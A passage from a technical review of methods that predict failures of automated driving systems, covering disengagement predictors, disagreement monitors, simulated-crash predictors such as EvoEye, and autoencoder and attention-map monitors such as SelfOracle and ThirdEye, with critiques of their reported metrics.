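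Kuhn drew the uneventful sequences at random, which made this kind of recognition easier because many of them probably show a car driving steadily along an easy road. He also does not mention splitting the training and test data by route, so some of the test junctions may also appear in the training data.

The motion-only version of the predictor became noticeably more accurate in the final three seconds, when the car was braking hard. The driving software had commanded that braking, so the predictor may have been recognizing a problem the software had already detected. If the car's safety system then ended automated driving, the predictor had partly learned to predict when that system would intervene. Kuhn pooled automatic disengagements with those triggered by the driver and left separating them to future work. His results therefore do not show how well the predictor recognizes cases in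 which the car would have kept driving without detecting a problem.

The contradictory plans are the best evidence that the predictor detects failures in advance. A car that repeatedly plans a lane change and fails to carry it out has a specific problem at that moment, wherever it is. The trajectory version also did better than the motion version at the longer distances, which is expected if the plans contain early signs of trouble. But even this signal could come partly from the road, since plans are shorter and more curved at junctions.

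The predictor probably detected hard places seven seconds before a disengagement, and also detected real symptoms of trouble in the last three or four seconds. The combined version's accuracy stayed high throughout the seven seconds, with no clear point at which detection began. Running it on the full minute before each disengagement would help test this explanation. If the score were already high a minute before, the predictor would be responding to the district rather than the coming failure. Another useful test would compare each disengagement with an uneventful pass through the same place at a similar speed.

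Recognizing hard places is still useful, because a driver who knows a difficult junction is coming can pay more attention. But a map of past disengagements might provide much of the same warning with far less effort, and Kuhn did not compare his predictor with one. He also tested it only on recordings, so the experiments don't show how drivers would react to the alarms.

### Disagreement with a second steering network

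A monitor can also work without recorded failures. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) proposed running a second, separately built system alongside the first and asking the human for help whenever the two disagree. Their first system was the original version of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Their second was a neural network that estimated a steering angle from forward-facing camera images.

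The data came from 16 Tesla cars and covered 420 hours of driving on Autopilot, with 6,500 disengagements. The second network learned from Autopilot's own steering in these data. The cars mostly drove straight, so Fridman and colleagues selected training images to make sharper steering angles as common as slight ones. This left about 100,000 images for training and 50,000 for validation. The network worked best when given the changes between frames over the past second.

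To measure disagreement, they limited both steering angles to the range from −10 to 10 degrees and divided them by 10. They then added up the differences over one second of video, which is 30 frames. If a is Autopilot's scaled angle and b is the second network's, the disagreement at frame t is:

D(t) = |a(t) − b(t)| + |a(t − 1) − b(t − 1)| + … + |a(t − 29) − b(t − 29)|

The system raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was 10, which corresponds to an average gap of about 3.3 degrees over the second.

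Fridman and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of one-second windows from ordinary driving and from the periods around disengagements. At the best threshold, the false alarm rate and the miss rate averaged 9.6%, so the accuracy was 90.4%. In their abstract, they instead report predicting 90.4% of the disengagements that human annotators had labelled as challenging. The test supports the figure only as an accuracy on balanced windows, and they treated all disengagements, whether started by the driver or by Autopilot, as challenging cases.

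The 90.4% is also not purely a prediction, because the period around a disengagement runs from five seconds before it to one second after. In that last second the driver has taken over, and the steering wheel may be moving in a way that Autopilot would not have chosen. Fridman and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the lowest error on the data they report, so new drives would probably give a somewhat lower figure.

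Kuhn rebuilt the method with BMW data and obtained an AUROC of 0.578 and an accuracy of 56.6%, little better than chance. He trained the second network on uneventful BMW driving, and its average steering error was 1.2, close to the 1.1 of Fridman's network. Poor reproduction of the steering network is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop in performance.

The setting probably explains much of the difference. Autopilot was mainly keeping the car in its lane, where disagreement about steering is a sensible warning sign. The BMW cars also drove through junctions, where a network that isn't given the route can't predict whether the car should turn, so it may disagree with a correct left turn. Comparing steering may miss a car's failure to brake for a pedestrian if its steering is correct. Kuhn's test also required predictions up to seven seconds ahead and used no data from after the disengagement.

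His more general explanation is that nothing guarantees two networks will disagree when one is about to fail. An experiment in the original paper supports this. Fridman and colleagues had two image-recognition networks classify the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and flagged those on which their first choices differed. This caught 57.6% of the main network's errors. In the other 42.4%, both networks made the same mistake, so comparing them could not reveal it.

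The comparison between the BMW predictor and Arguing Machines is somewhat unequal because only the BMW predictor was trained on thousands of recorded failures. Arguing Machines uses a second steering network, which a developer can set up before any disengagements have occurred. Fridman and colleagues also ran their system in a Tesla during the evening rush hour, and the driver's screen updated less than 200 milliseconds after the camera captured an image. They write that the system appeared to work reliably, but they don't report the number of correct and false alarms from that drive.

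### Learning from gaps between a model and human drivers

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) made what they believed was the first attempt to predict the failures of an automated driving model. They trained a network to estimate, from camera images and the car's recent motion, the speed and steering angle that a human driver would choose. They then trained a second network to predict where the first would be wrong, a method that did not require disengagements.

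A moment counts as a failure if the driving network's speed or steering angle differs from the human's by more than a set limit. With S and A for the human's speed and steering angle, S′ and A′ for the network's, and L and M for the limits, the rule is:

f(t) = 1 if |S − S′| ≥ L or |A − A′| ≥ M, and f(t) = 0 otherwise.

The label for a moment is positive if f equals 1 at that moment or at any of the next eight time steps, which cover two seconds. Recognizing a gap that already exists therefore also counts as a correct prediction. Hecker and colleagues tried three pairs of limits: 2 km/h and 5 degrees, 3 km/h and 7 degrees, and 5 km/h and 10 degrees.

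They divided about 150,000 video sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on one part and the failure predictor on another, then tested both on the third. A failure predictor needs separate training data because a driving network makes unusually few errors on the examples it was trained on. A predictor trained on those same examples would learn from a misleadingly small and easy set of mistakes.

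To test the predictor, Hecker and colleagues assumed that a human can take over for a fixed share of the driving time and handed over the moments with the highest predicted risk. They compared this with handing over at regular intervals. The predictor's advantage, which they call the safety gain, depended strongly on the definition of failure:

| Share of time with a human driving | Limits 2 km/h, 5° | Limits 3 km/h, 7° | Limits 5 km/h, 10° |
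|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6.9% | +23.1% | +52.5% |
| 25% | +19.0% | +64.7% | +153.7% |
| 40% | +34.9% | +116.2% | +349.9% |

The paper doesn't explain how it calculates the gain. The 349.9% makes sense if it compares the failures that remain, in which case the regular schedule would leave 60% of the failures and the predictor about 13%. It cannot compare the failures removed, because handing over 40% of the time at regular intervals should already remove about 40% of them, and several times that would exceed 100%. Under the strictest limits, the same calculation leaves about 44%. Hecker and colleagues suspect that small irregularities in the recorded human driving make the strict definition noisy. A speed difference of 2 km/h, for example, may only reflect the driver's unsteady foot on the pedal.

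The predictor also beat a method that hands over control when the driving network's output is most uncertain. Hecker and colleagues attribute this to training the predictor specifically on failures. Kuhn later gave the same explanation for his results.

The driving network also often failed at intersections, which Hecker and colleagues attributed largely to its lack of route planning. If the human turned right and the network predicted going straight, the rule recorded a failure, even though going straight might have been safe. A predictor trained on such labels learns that the human's route is uncertain at junctions, much as the route-command predictor of Advani and colleagues learned to recognize turns. Because the Swiss test was open-loop, it also cannot show whether any of these differences would have led to an accident or whether the network would have corrected itself a moment later.

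### Logs after the BMW studies

Kuhn notes that the BMW approach requires months of test drives before training can begin, and that projects with fewer vehicles may struggle to collect enough disengagements. The predictor also reflects the weaknesses of the software that was driving when the data was recorded. After engineers fix a fault, the old recordings still train the predictor to flag it, and they may contain no examples of a new fault. In 2020 Kuhn and colleagues wrote that no public data on real disengagements existed, so others could not check their results on similar data.

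The 2025 studies of robotaxi and bus takeovers used fleet logs to retrain a driving policy, while Cheng and colleagues trained their 2026 predictor on simulated crashes.

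## Predictors trained on simulated crashes

Simulated crashes are much quicker to collect than takeovers on the road. Cheng and colleagues ran Apollo in CARLA for 24 hours and recorded 338 collisions in 561 drives.

The crashes were frequent because the team designed the traffic to be dangerous. In the motorway scenario, six other vehicles follow, overtake, cut in from adjacent lanes and brake suddenly. In the junction scenario, Apollo crosses a four-way intersection while five vehicles turn across its path, cross from the side or merge. Twenty settings on the motorway and 10 at the junction, such as starting speeds and the timing of a cut-in, vary from drive to drive. About a third of the motorway drives and three quarters of the junction drives ended in a collision.

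Apollo had to detect the other vehicles from simulated sensor data. Many earlier simulation studies instead gave the driving software the vehicles' true positions, which removes perception errors from the test.

### How FusionMonitor computes its score

The team's system, EvoEye, consists of a failure predictor called FusionMonitor and a procedure called BlindSpotEvolver that collects new drives to train it on.

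FusionMonitor turns each module's message into a fixed-length list of numbers. Because the number of nearby vehicles varies, FusionMonitor applies the same small neural network to every detected vehicle and combines the results in a weighted average. It learns the weights, so one threatening vehicle can count for more than several harmless ones. It processes the predicted paths of those vehicles the same way. Apollo's own planned path and control commands have a fixed size and go through ordinary networks.

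Another network merges the four lists into one description of the frame. FusionMonitor joins the descriptions of the latest five frames in time order, and its last layers use them to score the risk of a collision within three seconds. The whole predictor has about 25,000 parameters, roughly as many as Kuhn's motion-only network, and takes 2.49 milliseconds per prediction on an ordinary processor.

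Cheng and colleagues tested these design choices with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On the motorway, F1 rose from 22.5% with a single frame to 30.1% with five, then fell to 28.5% with seven. Using only the perception messages gave 28.3% on the motorway and 62.0% at the junction, where using all four modules gave 67.8%. Most of the predictive power therefore comes from the positions and movements of other vehicles. Messages from the other modules helped only modestly, although the team argues that crashes emerge from interactions between modules. The motorway test also contained only 25 crashes.

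### Two warning signals that need no training

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. For a car following another in the same lane, with a gap d, rear speed v_r and front speed v_f, it is:

TTC = d / (v_r − v_f), if v_r > v_f

A car travelling at 30 m/s, 40 metres behind one travelling at 20 m/s, has a TTC of 4 seconds. If both cars travel at the same speed, the TTC is infinite, no matter how small the gap is.

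Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) also allows for what the car in front might do next. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. Their rule for following another car assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as one can reasonably expect, at a rate b_max. The rear car needs a response time ρ, during which it may still accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. The smallest safe gap is:

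d_min = max[0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)]

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. In an invented example, both cars travel at 30 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 5 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The safe gap is about 55 metres. Raising b_max makes the rule safer but more cautious. With an infinite b_max, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and the gap would grow to 111 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set these values.

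RSS has further rules on cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding accidents that others cause. It is meant to ensure that an automated vehicle never causes a crash, not to predict every crash the vehicle will be in. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that, under these principles, a vehicle is not responsible for a collision caused by another driver's reckless cut-in.

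### Why both signals failed on the motorway

Cheng and colleagues set each method's alarm threshold on separate validation drives, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. They also included a predictor based on reconstruction error, which measures how much the modules' messages differ from those in normal driving. The table gives the results before BlindSpotEvolver collected any new drives. Recall by drive counts an alarm at any point in the drive.

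| Method | Motorway AUROC | Recall by moment | Recall by drive | Junction AUROC | Recall by moment | Recall by drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0.558 | 0% | 0% | 0.857 | 35.0% | 100% |
| RSS | 0.599 | 0% | 12.0% | 0.506 | 2.0% | 32.3% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.579 | 11.1% | 96.0% | 0.714 | 23.4% | 82.8% |
| FusionMonitor | 0.774 | 48.9% | 100% | 0.918 | 64.8% | 99.0% |

TTC raised no alarm in any of the 25 motorway drives that ended in a collision. The paper's general explanation is that such indicators suit particular kinds of conflict and use only a few facts about how the vehicles are moving.

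Time to collision (TTC) can understate the danger of a cut-in. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s when another, at 28 m/s, moves into its lane 10 metres ahead. The TTC is 5 seconds, which seems safe. But if the car in front then brakes at 6 m/s² and the car behind does not react, they collide after about 1.5 seconds. Before the lane change, a TTC calculated along the lane would not have included the other car.

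RSS would flag that 10-metre gap immediately, but it would also flag much ordinary motorway driving, in which people follow one another more closely than 55 metres. If safe drives contain many of the same violations, limiting false alarms requires a threshold that excludes most of them. This may be why RSS did little better than chance, although the result also depends on the parameter values the team chose.

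TTC can still give a useful warning of some cut-ins. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) examined nine simulated collisions of a commercial driving system. TTC crossed its danger limit an average of 2.24 seconds before impact, while the braking rate needed to avoid the crash crossed its own limit only 0.23 seconds before. These lead times do not show how often safe traffic would cross the same limits. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, held every method to a target false positive rate.

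At the junction, where vehicles approach each other quickly on crossing paths, TTC was much more informative. It raised an alarm in all 99 collision drives, but also in all 33 safe ones, and its median lead time was only 1.1 seconds. FusionMonitor's median lead time was 2.8 seconds at the junction and 4.2 seconds on the motorway. Reconstruction error gave a lead time of 3.7 seconds at the junction but missed 17 of the collisions.

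FusionMonitor was clearly the best of the four. On the motorway, it still recognized all 25 collisions when the team required three alarm frames in a row, so its alarms there were not just isolated spikes. However, it also raised at least one alarm in most safe drives at a target false positive rate of 5%. Lowering the target to 1% reduced its per-moment recall to about 25% in both scenarios.

### Searching for the predictor's mistakes

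More simulation does not automatically produce a better predictor, because many new drives resemble those it already handles well. BlindSpotEvolver therefore looks for drives that the current predictor scores badly. If a drive x has n moments, with scores ŷ and correct labels y, its error is:

f(x) = (|ŷ₁ − y₁| + |ŷ₂ − y₂| + … + |ŷₙ − yₙ|) / n

The formula gives no special weight to misses, so a score of 0.9 at a safe moment adds as much to the sum as a score of 0.1 just before a crash. A predictor that outputs 0 throughout a 20-second drive ending in a crash has an error of only 0.15, because only three of the 20 seconds are labeled positive.

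BlindSpotEvolver picks an earlier drive at random, averages the predictor's errors on all drives with similar settings (within 20% of each setting's range), and adds the standard deviation of those errors. The higher the total, the more likely BlindSpotEvolver is to draw the next drive's settings from the same neighbourhood rather than from the whole range. It then runs the drive and adds the recording to the training data. After every 20 new drives, it retrains the predictor and recalculates all the errors.

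This step moves the search away from a neighbourhood only if retraining has reduced the errors there. Cheng and colleagues call the step density-aware and say that it avoids regions they have already sampled well, but the formula does not include the number of drives in a neighbourhood.

The team ran three methods for six hours of simulation each per scenario: this search, uniform sampling, which draws settings at random, and AVFuzzer, a genetic algorithm that searches for crashes. The table gives F1 at the 5% setting. The "missed moments" columns cover the dangerous moments that the initial predictor missed, plus the safe moments from the same drives.

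| Extra training data | Motorway, all test drives | Motorway, missed moments | Junction, all test drives | Junction, missed moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 0% | 67.8% | 0% |
| Uniform sampling | 30.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% | 42.7% |
| Crash-seeking search | 28.4% | 10.8% | 68.1% | 37.2% |
| BlindSpotEvolver | 34.4% | 22.2% | 71.5% | 48.4% |

On the full test sets, BlindSpotEvolver beat the better of the two alternatives by 4.4 points on the motorway and 2.2 points at the junction. Its largest lead, 13.2 points, came on the missed motorway moments at the 1% setting. The initial predictor scores zero on these moments by construction, so almost any retraining would appear to improve on it. Comparing the search methods with each other is fairer because all three started from the same predictor.

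After the search, AUROC was 0.800 on the motorway and 0.943 at the junction, and recall by moment was 56.4% and 75.0%, respectively. Adding six more hours of random motorway drives did not improve the predictor, and adding data from a search for crashes made it slightly worse. A search for crashes can keep finding collisions that the predictor already recognizes, and it does not target the safe but alarming drives that cause false positives.

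The test drives all used the same two scenarios with new settings, so the results do not show whether FusionMonitor would work at a junction with a different layout, let alone on a real road.

### Using near misses to find crashes

A small change to a drive that ended safely can turn it into a crash. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that uses this idea to test driving software in the CARLA simulator. Foresee searches a completed drive for vehicles and pedestrians that came close to the automated car. It slightly varies the car's recorded speed and rate of turn to find encounters that nearly became collisions. It then restarts the simulation shortly before the riskiest moments, changes the nearest vehicle's model or steering, and runs the new scene.

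Foresee exposed 38% more failures than a version that chose the moments with SelfOracle, a predictor based on reconstruction error, and 129% more than random choice. These figures measure how well Foresee directs testing. A vehicle could not use Foresee as it stands while driving, because it picks its moments after the drive has finished. But it could supply a failure predictor with pairs of very similar drives, one safe and one ending in a crash.

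### Forecasting the distance from the lane centre

FusionMonitor learns from yes-or-no labels, which treat a car that missed a collision by a few centimetres like one on an empty road. An alternative is to forecast a safety metric, a continuous measure of how close the vehicle is to breaking a safety requirement. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, did this for a car that had to stay within 5 metres of the centre of a simulated track. If c is the distance from the centre, the metric is:

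y(t) = |c(t)| − 5

The metric is negative while the car is within the limit. The monitor forecasts the metric for each of the next three seconds and raises an alarm if any forecast is zero or above.

The forecasting network estimates a range of values because a single best guess would miss many unlikely but dangerous outcomes. The metric should stay below the network's 95th-percentile forecast 95% of the time. Engineers can use a higher percentile to miss fewer of these outcomes, but they will get more false alarms.

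A neural network steered the car from camera images in the Udacity driving simulator. Sharifi and colleagues cut recordings of 31 laps in clear weather, fog, rain and snow into 175 episodes, totaling about 51 minutes of driving. The forecaster received the past three seconds of steering commands and distances, along with the weather and the car's starting position. It needed no access to the steering network's internals.

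They compared four kinds of forecasting network, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which uses attention to select the most relevant past information, was the best at predicting violations:

| Forecast used for the alarm | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 62.7% | 88.0% |
| 95th percentile | 91.8% | 71.4% |
| 97.5th percentile | 94.9% | 67.9% |
| 99.5th percentile | 98.5% | 60.5% |

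The recall is impressive for so little data, but the test was easy in some respects. The forecaster was trained on the earlier part of each episode and tested on the later part, so the track and weather were the same in both. The alarm rule also counts violations that have already begun if they continue into the forecast period.

The second effect probably matters more in the paper's other experiment, in which a simulated aircraft taxis on a runway. The aircraft's network often mistook a line more than 5 metres to the side for the centreline and kept following it. Even the median forecast reached a recall of 98.5%, but it is much easier to predict that an aircraft already following the wrong line will keep following it than to predict the original mistake.

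When a predictor forecasts a distance, engineers can change the safety limit without relabelling the data. This approach works best when the distance moves gradually towards the limit, as it does when a car drifts out of its lane. It works less well for sudden changes, such as when another vehicle cuts in and the gap to the car ahead shrinks from 100 metres to 10. Briand later co-wrote the EvoEye paper, which predicts collisions directly.

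### Simulated failures of end-to-end planners

Liang and colleagues trained their 2026 predictor, which reads a planner's internal representations, on failures of three end-to-end planners in Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes. Each planner drove the routes itself. The team used 132 routes for training, 44 for validation and 44 for testing. The results for failures within two seconds, at a false positive rate of 5%, were:

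| Planner | AUROC | Failures with a warning | Average lead time, misses counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
| VAD | 0.853 | 71.3% | 1.23 s |

When the predictor warned, it did so an average of 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead, close to the test's two-second maximum. It warned earlier of rule violations and collisions with stationary objects than of collisions with moving road users. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the alarm thresholds came from the test routes.

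A simpler monitor for DriveTransformer measured only how much recent plans and controls had changed. It warned of 50.5% of failures, slightly more than the trained predictor, but its AUROC was much lower, at 0.715, and its average lead time was slightly shorter. Kuhn's finding that contradictory plans precede disengagements therefore has some support in a very different driving system.

Like the EvoEye scenarios, Bench2Drive contains far more danger than ordinary traffic. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that its routes are about 150 metres long and that each contains exactly one safety-critical situation. A predictor trained on these routes gets very few examples of uneventful driving, which makes up most driving on real roads and should not trigger an alarm.

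## Autoencoders and attention maps for lane-keeping networks

SelfOracle and ThirdEye predict failures in networks that keep a simulated car on the road. They learn only from normal driving and treat anything sufficiently unlike it as a warning. Developers can therefore build them before any failure has been recorded, which is not possible for predictors trained on takeovers or simulated crashes. However, their training does not link an unusual score to an actual failure.

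### The Udacity test bed

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) tested SelfOracle in Udacity's driving simulator. The car drives alone on one of three closed tracks (Lake, Jungle and Mountain) at up to 30 mph. A neural network computes the steering angle from front-camera images. It learned by imitating a person who drove ten laps of each track in good weather. The team trained three publicly available networks, Epoch, Chauffeur and Nvidia's DAVE-2, until each could drive several laps in those conditions without a failure.

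They then added rain, fog or snow that grew heavier and lighter over a 60-second cycle, and a day-night cycle of the same length. The heaviest rain had 100 times as many drops as the lightest. They counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road, and the simulator then put it back on the track at the next waypoint. They ran 72 drives of two laps each, one for every combination of three networks, three tracks and eight conditions, including normal weather.

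The steering networks' training data included no bad weather, so failures in this test coincide with unusual images by design. This favors a predictor that measures how unusual an image is.

### How SelfOracle sets its threshold

SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from it. The version that predicted the most failures compressed each image into just two numbers. Trained only on images of normal driving, an autoencoder learns to rebuild familiar scenes fairly well and usually does worse on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original pixel values x and the rebuilt values x′. For an image with N values (width × height × colour channels), it is:

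e = [(x₁ − x′₁)² + (x₂ − x′₂)² + … + (x_N − x′_N)²] / N

A single odd frame rarely affects the driving, so SelfOracle averages the errors of the latest k frames before comparing them with a threshold.

Choosing the threshold directly from the recorded errors is risky because very large errors are rare in normal driving. If none of the recorded errors exceeded some high value, the estimated false alarm rate above it would be zero, which is too optimistic. Stocco and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve, the Gamma distribution, to the errors from normal driving. It covers only positive values and has a long right tail. With shape α and rate β, its density is:

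f(e) = β^α × e^(α − 1) × exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

Here Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The threshold θ is the error that normal images exceed with a chosen probability ε:

P(e > θ) = ε

For the training images of DAVE-2, the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. A false alarm rate of 5% requires a threshold of about 0.056, and a rate of 1% requires about 0.065.

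In an invented example with k = 5, low sun dazzles the camera for one frame, and the errors are 0.040, 0.042, 0.090, 0.041 and 0.042. Their average is 0.051, which raises no alarm at either setting. Later it starts to rain, and the errors rise through 0.055, 0.058, 0.061, 0.063 and 0.066. Their average is 0.061, which raises an alarm at the 5% setting but not at the 1% setting.

The Gamma curve is based on the assumption that each pixel's error follows a normal distribution, which can only be approximately true. The 5% setting still worked as intended, with a measured false positive rate of 4.6% in normal driving, but the 1% setting gave a rate of only 0.2%. Smoothing may explain part of this shortfall, because averages vary less than the single-frame errors used to fit the curve.

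### What the 77% measures

Stocco and colleagues compared four kinds of autoencoder with an LSTM, which predicts the current frame from the previous ones. They also rebuilt the input check from DeepRoad, an earlier testing tool, which uses a network trained on ordinary photographs to measure how far an image is from the training images. The results at the 5% setting, for all three driving networks together, were:

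| Method | AUROC | Recall | Precision | False positive rate, altered conditions | False positive rate, normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77.0% | 28.3% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72.4% | 29.8% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 55.9% | 30.2% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| LSTM | 0.915 | 9.8% | 31.5% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 3.6% | 19.4% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
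| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 32.7% | 12.1% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The variational autoencoder, which also learns how the codes of normal images are distributed, raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones, and missed 121 failures, for a recall of 77%. At the 1% setting, its recall fell to 55.9%, slightly below the 59.7% of the simple autoencoder, which has a single hidden layer. In a preprint of the same title, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) reported a 1% false alarm rate in normal driving alongside the 77% recall, but the rate in the published table is 4.6%. The team counted alarms in windows of about three seconds, so 4.6% is roughly one false alarm per minute on a sunny track.

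The LSTM ranked dangerous moments above safe ones almost as well as the variational autoencoder did, but it missed 90% of the failures, evidently because its threshold was too high. A threshold set using only normal driving data controls the rate of false alarms but not the share of failures detected.

The abstract's claim that SelfOracle predicts 77% of failures "up to six seconds in advance" combines two experiments. In the first, an alarm counted towards the 77% only if it came in a three-second window that ended 50 frames, or more than four seconds, before the failure. In the second, the team varied this gap, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance over all thresholds, declined only slightly up to 60 frames, or about six seconds. The paper gives no recall for the second experiment.

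Stocco and colleagues were surprised by how little the longer gap mattered, and they warn that the tracks may be responsible, because the weather changed gradually. Six seconds is a tenth of the weather cycle, so rain heavy enough to push the car off the road was probably already heavy six seconds earlier. SelfOracle may therefore have detected bad weather rather than an approaching failure, much as the BMW predictor seems to have detected difficult junctions. Measured rainfall would have been a useful baseline, but the only outside method in the comparison was DeepRoad.

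The results for the individual driving networks support this reading. Chauffeur had 121 failures in the test, compared with 196 for DAVE-2 and 209 for Epoch. The variational autoencoder raised 392 false alarms with Chauffeur driving, 304 with DAVE-2 and 331 with Epoch. It receives only the camera images, so its alarms do not account for a better network's ability to drive in the same rain. Its precision was 20% with Chauffeur and about 33% with the other two.

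### ThirdEye and the attention map

Two years later, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, used information from inside the steering network. ThirdEye calculates an attention map, an image of which pixels most affect the steering. If f(x) is the steering angle for image x, the basic map is the derivative of the angle with respect to each pixel:

h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x

A high value means a small change to the pixel would noticeably change the steering. Such maps can be noisy, so ThirdEye uses SmoothGrad, an existing method that adds random noise to 20 copies of the image, calculates a map for each and averages the maps. In normal driving, the bright areas of DAVE-2's map follow the edges of the lane. In an example from a few seconds before the car left the road, much of the attention had moved to the background.

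The team tried three ways of turning a map into a single score. The first score is the map's average brightness, on the assumption that attention becomes weaker and more scattered when the network drives badly. The second is the average change since the previous frame, because a rapidly changing map may indicate that the network's attention has not settled on the relevant parts of the scene. For the third, they trained a variational autoencoder on maps from normal driving and measured its error in reconstructing the new map.

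The formula for the change score subtracts the previous map from the current one pixel by pixel and averages the signed differences. If a bright area moved from the road to the sky without changing brightness, the increases and decreases would cancel and the score would be zero. The software may calculate the score differently, because negative changes would not fit the Gamma distribution the team used for all three scores.

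ThirdEye takes either the average or the highest score in each one-second window. Like SelfOracle, it sets the threshold by fitting a Gamma distribution to scores from normal driving, with a target false positive rate of 5%. The highest score worked much better than the average for all three versions of ThirdEye.

### ThirdEye compared with SelfOracle

Stocco and colleagues tested both predictors on 349 failures of DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator. About a third occurred in unusual conditions, which were either moderate (rain, fog or snow in normal light) or extreme (changes in both light and weather). The rest came from faulty versions of DAVE-2, called mutants, driving in sunshine. The tool DeepCrime created the mutants by adding realistic training mistakes, such as wrong labels or an unsuitable learning rate. The team discarded mutants that could not drive at all.

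They summarized precision P and recall R with the F3 score, which gives recall much more weight:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

A predictor that catches every failure has an F3 of 81% even if only 30% of its alarms are correct. The table gives precision, recall and F3, in that order, averaged over windows one, two and three seconds before the failure. All versions use the highest score in the window.

| Test | ThirdEye, average | ThirdEye, change | ThirdEye, reconstruction | SelfOracle |
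|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme conditions | 39 / 90 / 81% | 30 / 100 / 80% | 27 / 89 / 79% | 23 / 87 / 33% |
| Moderate conditions | 44 / 78 / 72% | 34 / 96 / 80% | 34 / 98 / 82% | 23 / 98 / 69% |
| Faulty networks | 82 / 100 / 98% | 69 / 100 / 96% | 69 / 100 / 96% | 48 / 74 / 69% |
| Overall | 55 / 89 / 83% | 44 / 99 / 85% | 44 / 96 / 85% | 31 / 86 / 57% |

From these scores, Stocco and colleagues calculate an F3 gain of 142% in extreme conditions and 49% overall. Both figures depend on SelfOracle's F3 score of 33%, which looks wrong, because a precision of 23% and a recall of 87% give an F3 of about 68%. The published scores are averages over several conditions, so they need not match the formula exactly, but the discrepancy is much smaller elsewhere in the table. If 68% is correct, the gain would be about 18% in extreme conditions and 24% overall.

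ThirdEye's advantage is clearest with the faulty networks. SelfOracle detected 97% of failures one second ahead but only 54% three seconds ahead, while the change version of ThirdEye detected 100% at both times. In one example, a faulty network missed a right-hand bend and drove the car straight off the road. ThirdEye's score rose sharply a few seconds before the car left the road, while SelfOracle's passed the threshold only once the car was on the grass and the image had become unfamiliar.

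ThirdEye's perfect recall may exaggerate how well it anticipates a particular failure. Stocco and colleagues set the threshold using the unmutated DAVE-2, whose attention maps probably differ from a mutant's everywhere on the track. A score that stayed high for the whole lap would catch every failure without indicating when one was about to happen. Stocco and colleagues attribute the stable results to the mutants' constant uncertainty. Identifying a badly trained network is useful, but developers could do that before deploying the car.

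Counting false alarms on stretches of road that a mutant drove safely would settle the question, but the paper is unclear about where the team counted them. In the description of the metrics, false positives come from normal drives, but the results section refers to precision in anomalous conditions. The results table has no false positive rate.

### Retraining the predictor on its own false alarms

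SelfOracle raises false alarms on sunny tracks because some parts of a track appear in few training images, so the autoencoder reconstructs them poorly even though the car drives through them without trouble. Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, collect such images during use and retrain the autoencoder on them. The new images don't need labels because the autoencoder learns by copying its input.

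To identify false alarms, the method compares the reconstruction error with a separate measure of how well the car is driving. One option is the car's distance from the centre of the road, which must stay below 1.5 metres on the Lake and Mountain tracks and 0.5 metres on the Jungle track. The other is the steering network's uncertainty, estimated by randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much its outputs vary. If the reconstruction error is high but the car is near the centre, or the network's uncertainty is low, the method treats the alarm as probably false and stores the image.

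In an earlier workshop paper, *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, Stocco and Tonella (2020) had retrained the autoencoder on extra copies of these images and fewer of the familiar ones. This made it rebuild some familiar scenes worse than before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The newer method leaves the number of images alone and gives each one a weight w based on its reconstruction error e before retraining. The autoencoder then minimizes:

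L = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_n e_n

The errors e in this sum change during training, while the weights are fixed. Poorly reconstructed images therefore influence training most, but well-reconstructed ones still have some effect.

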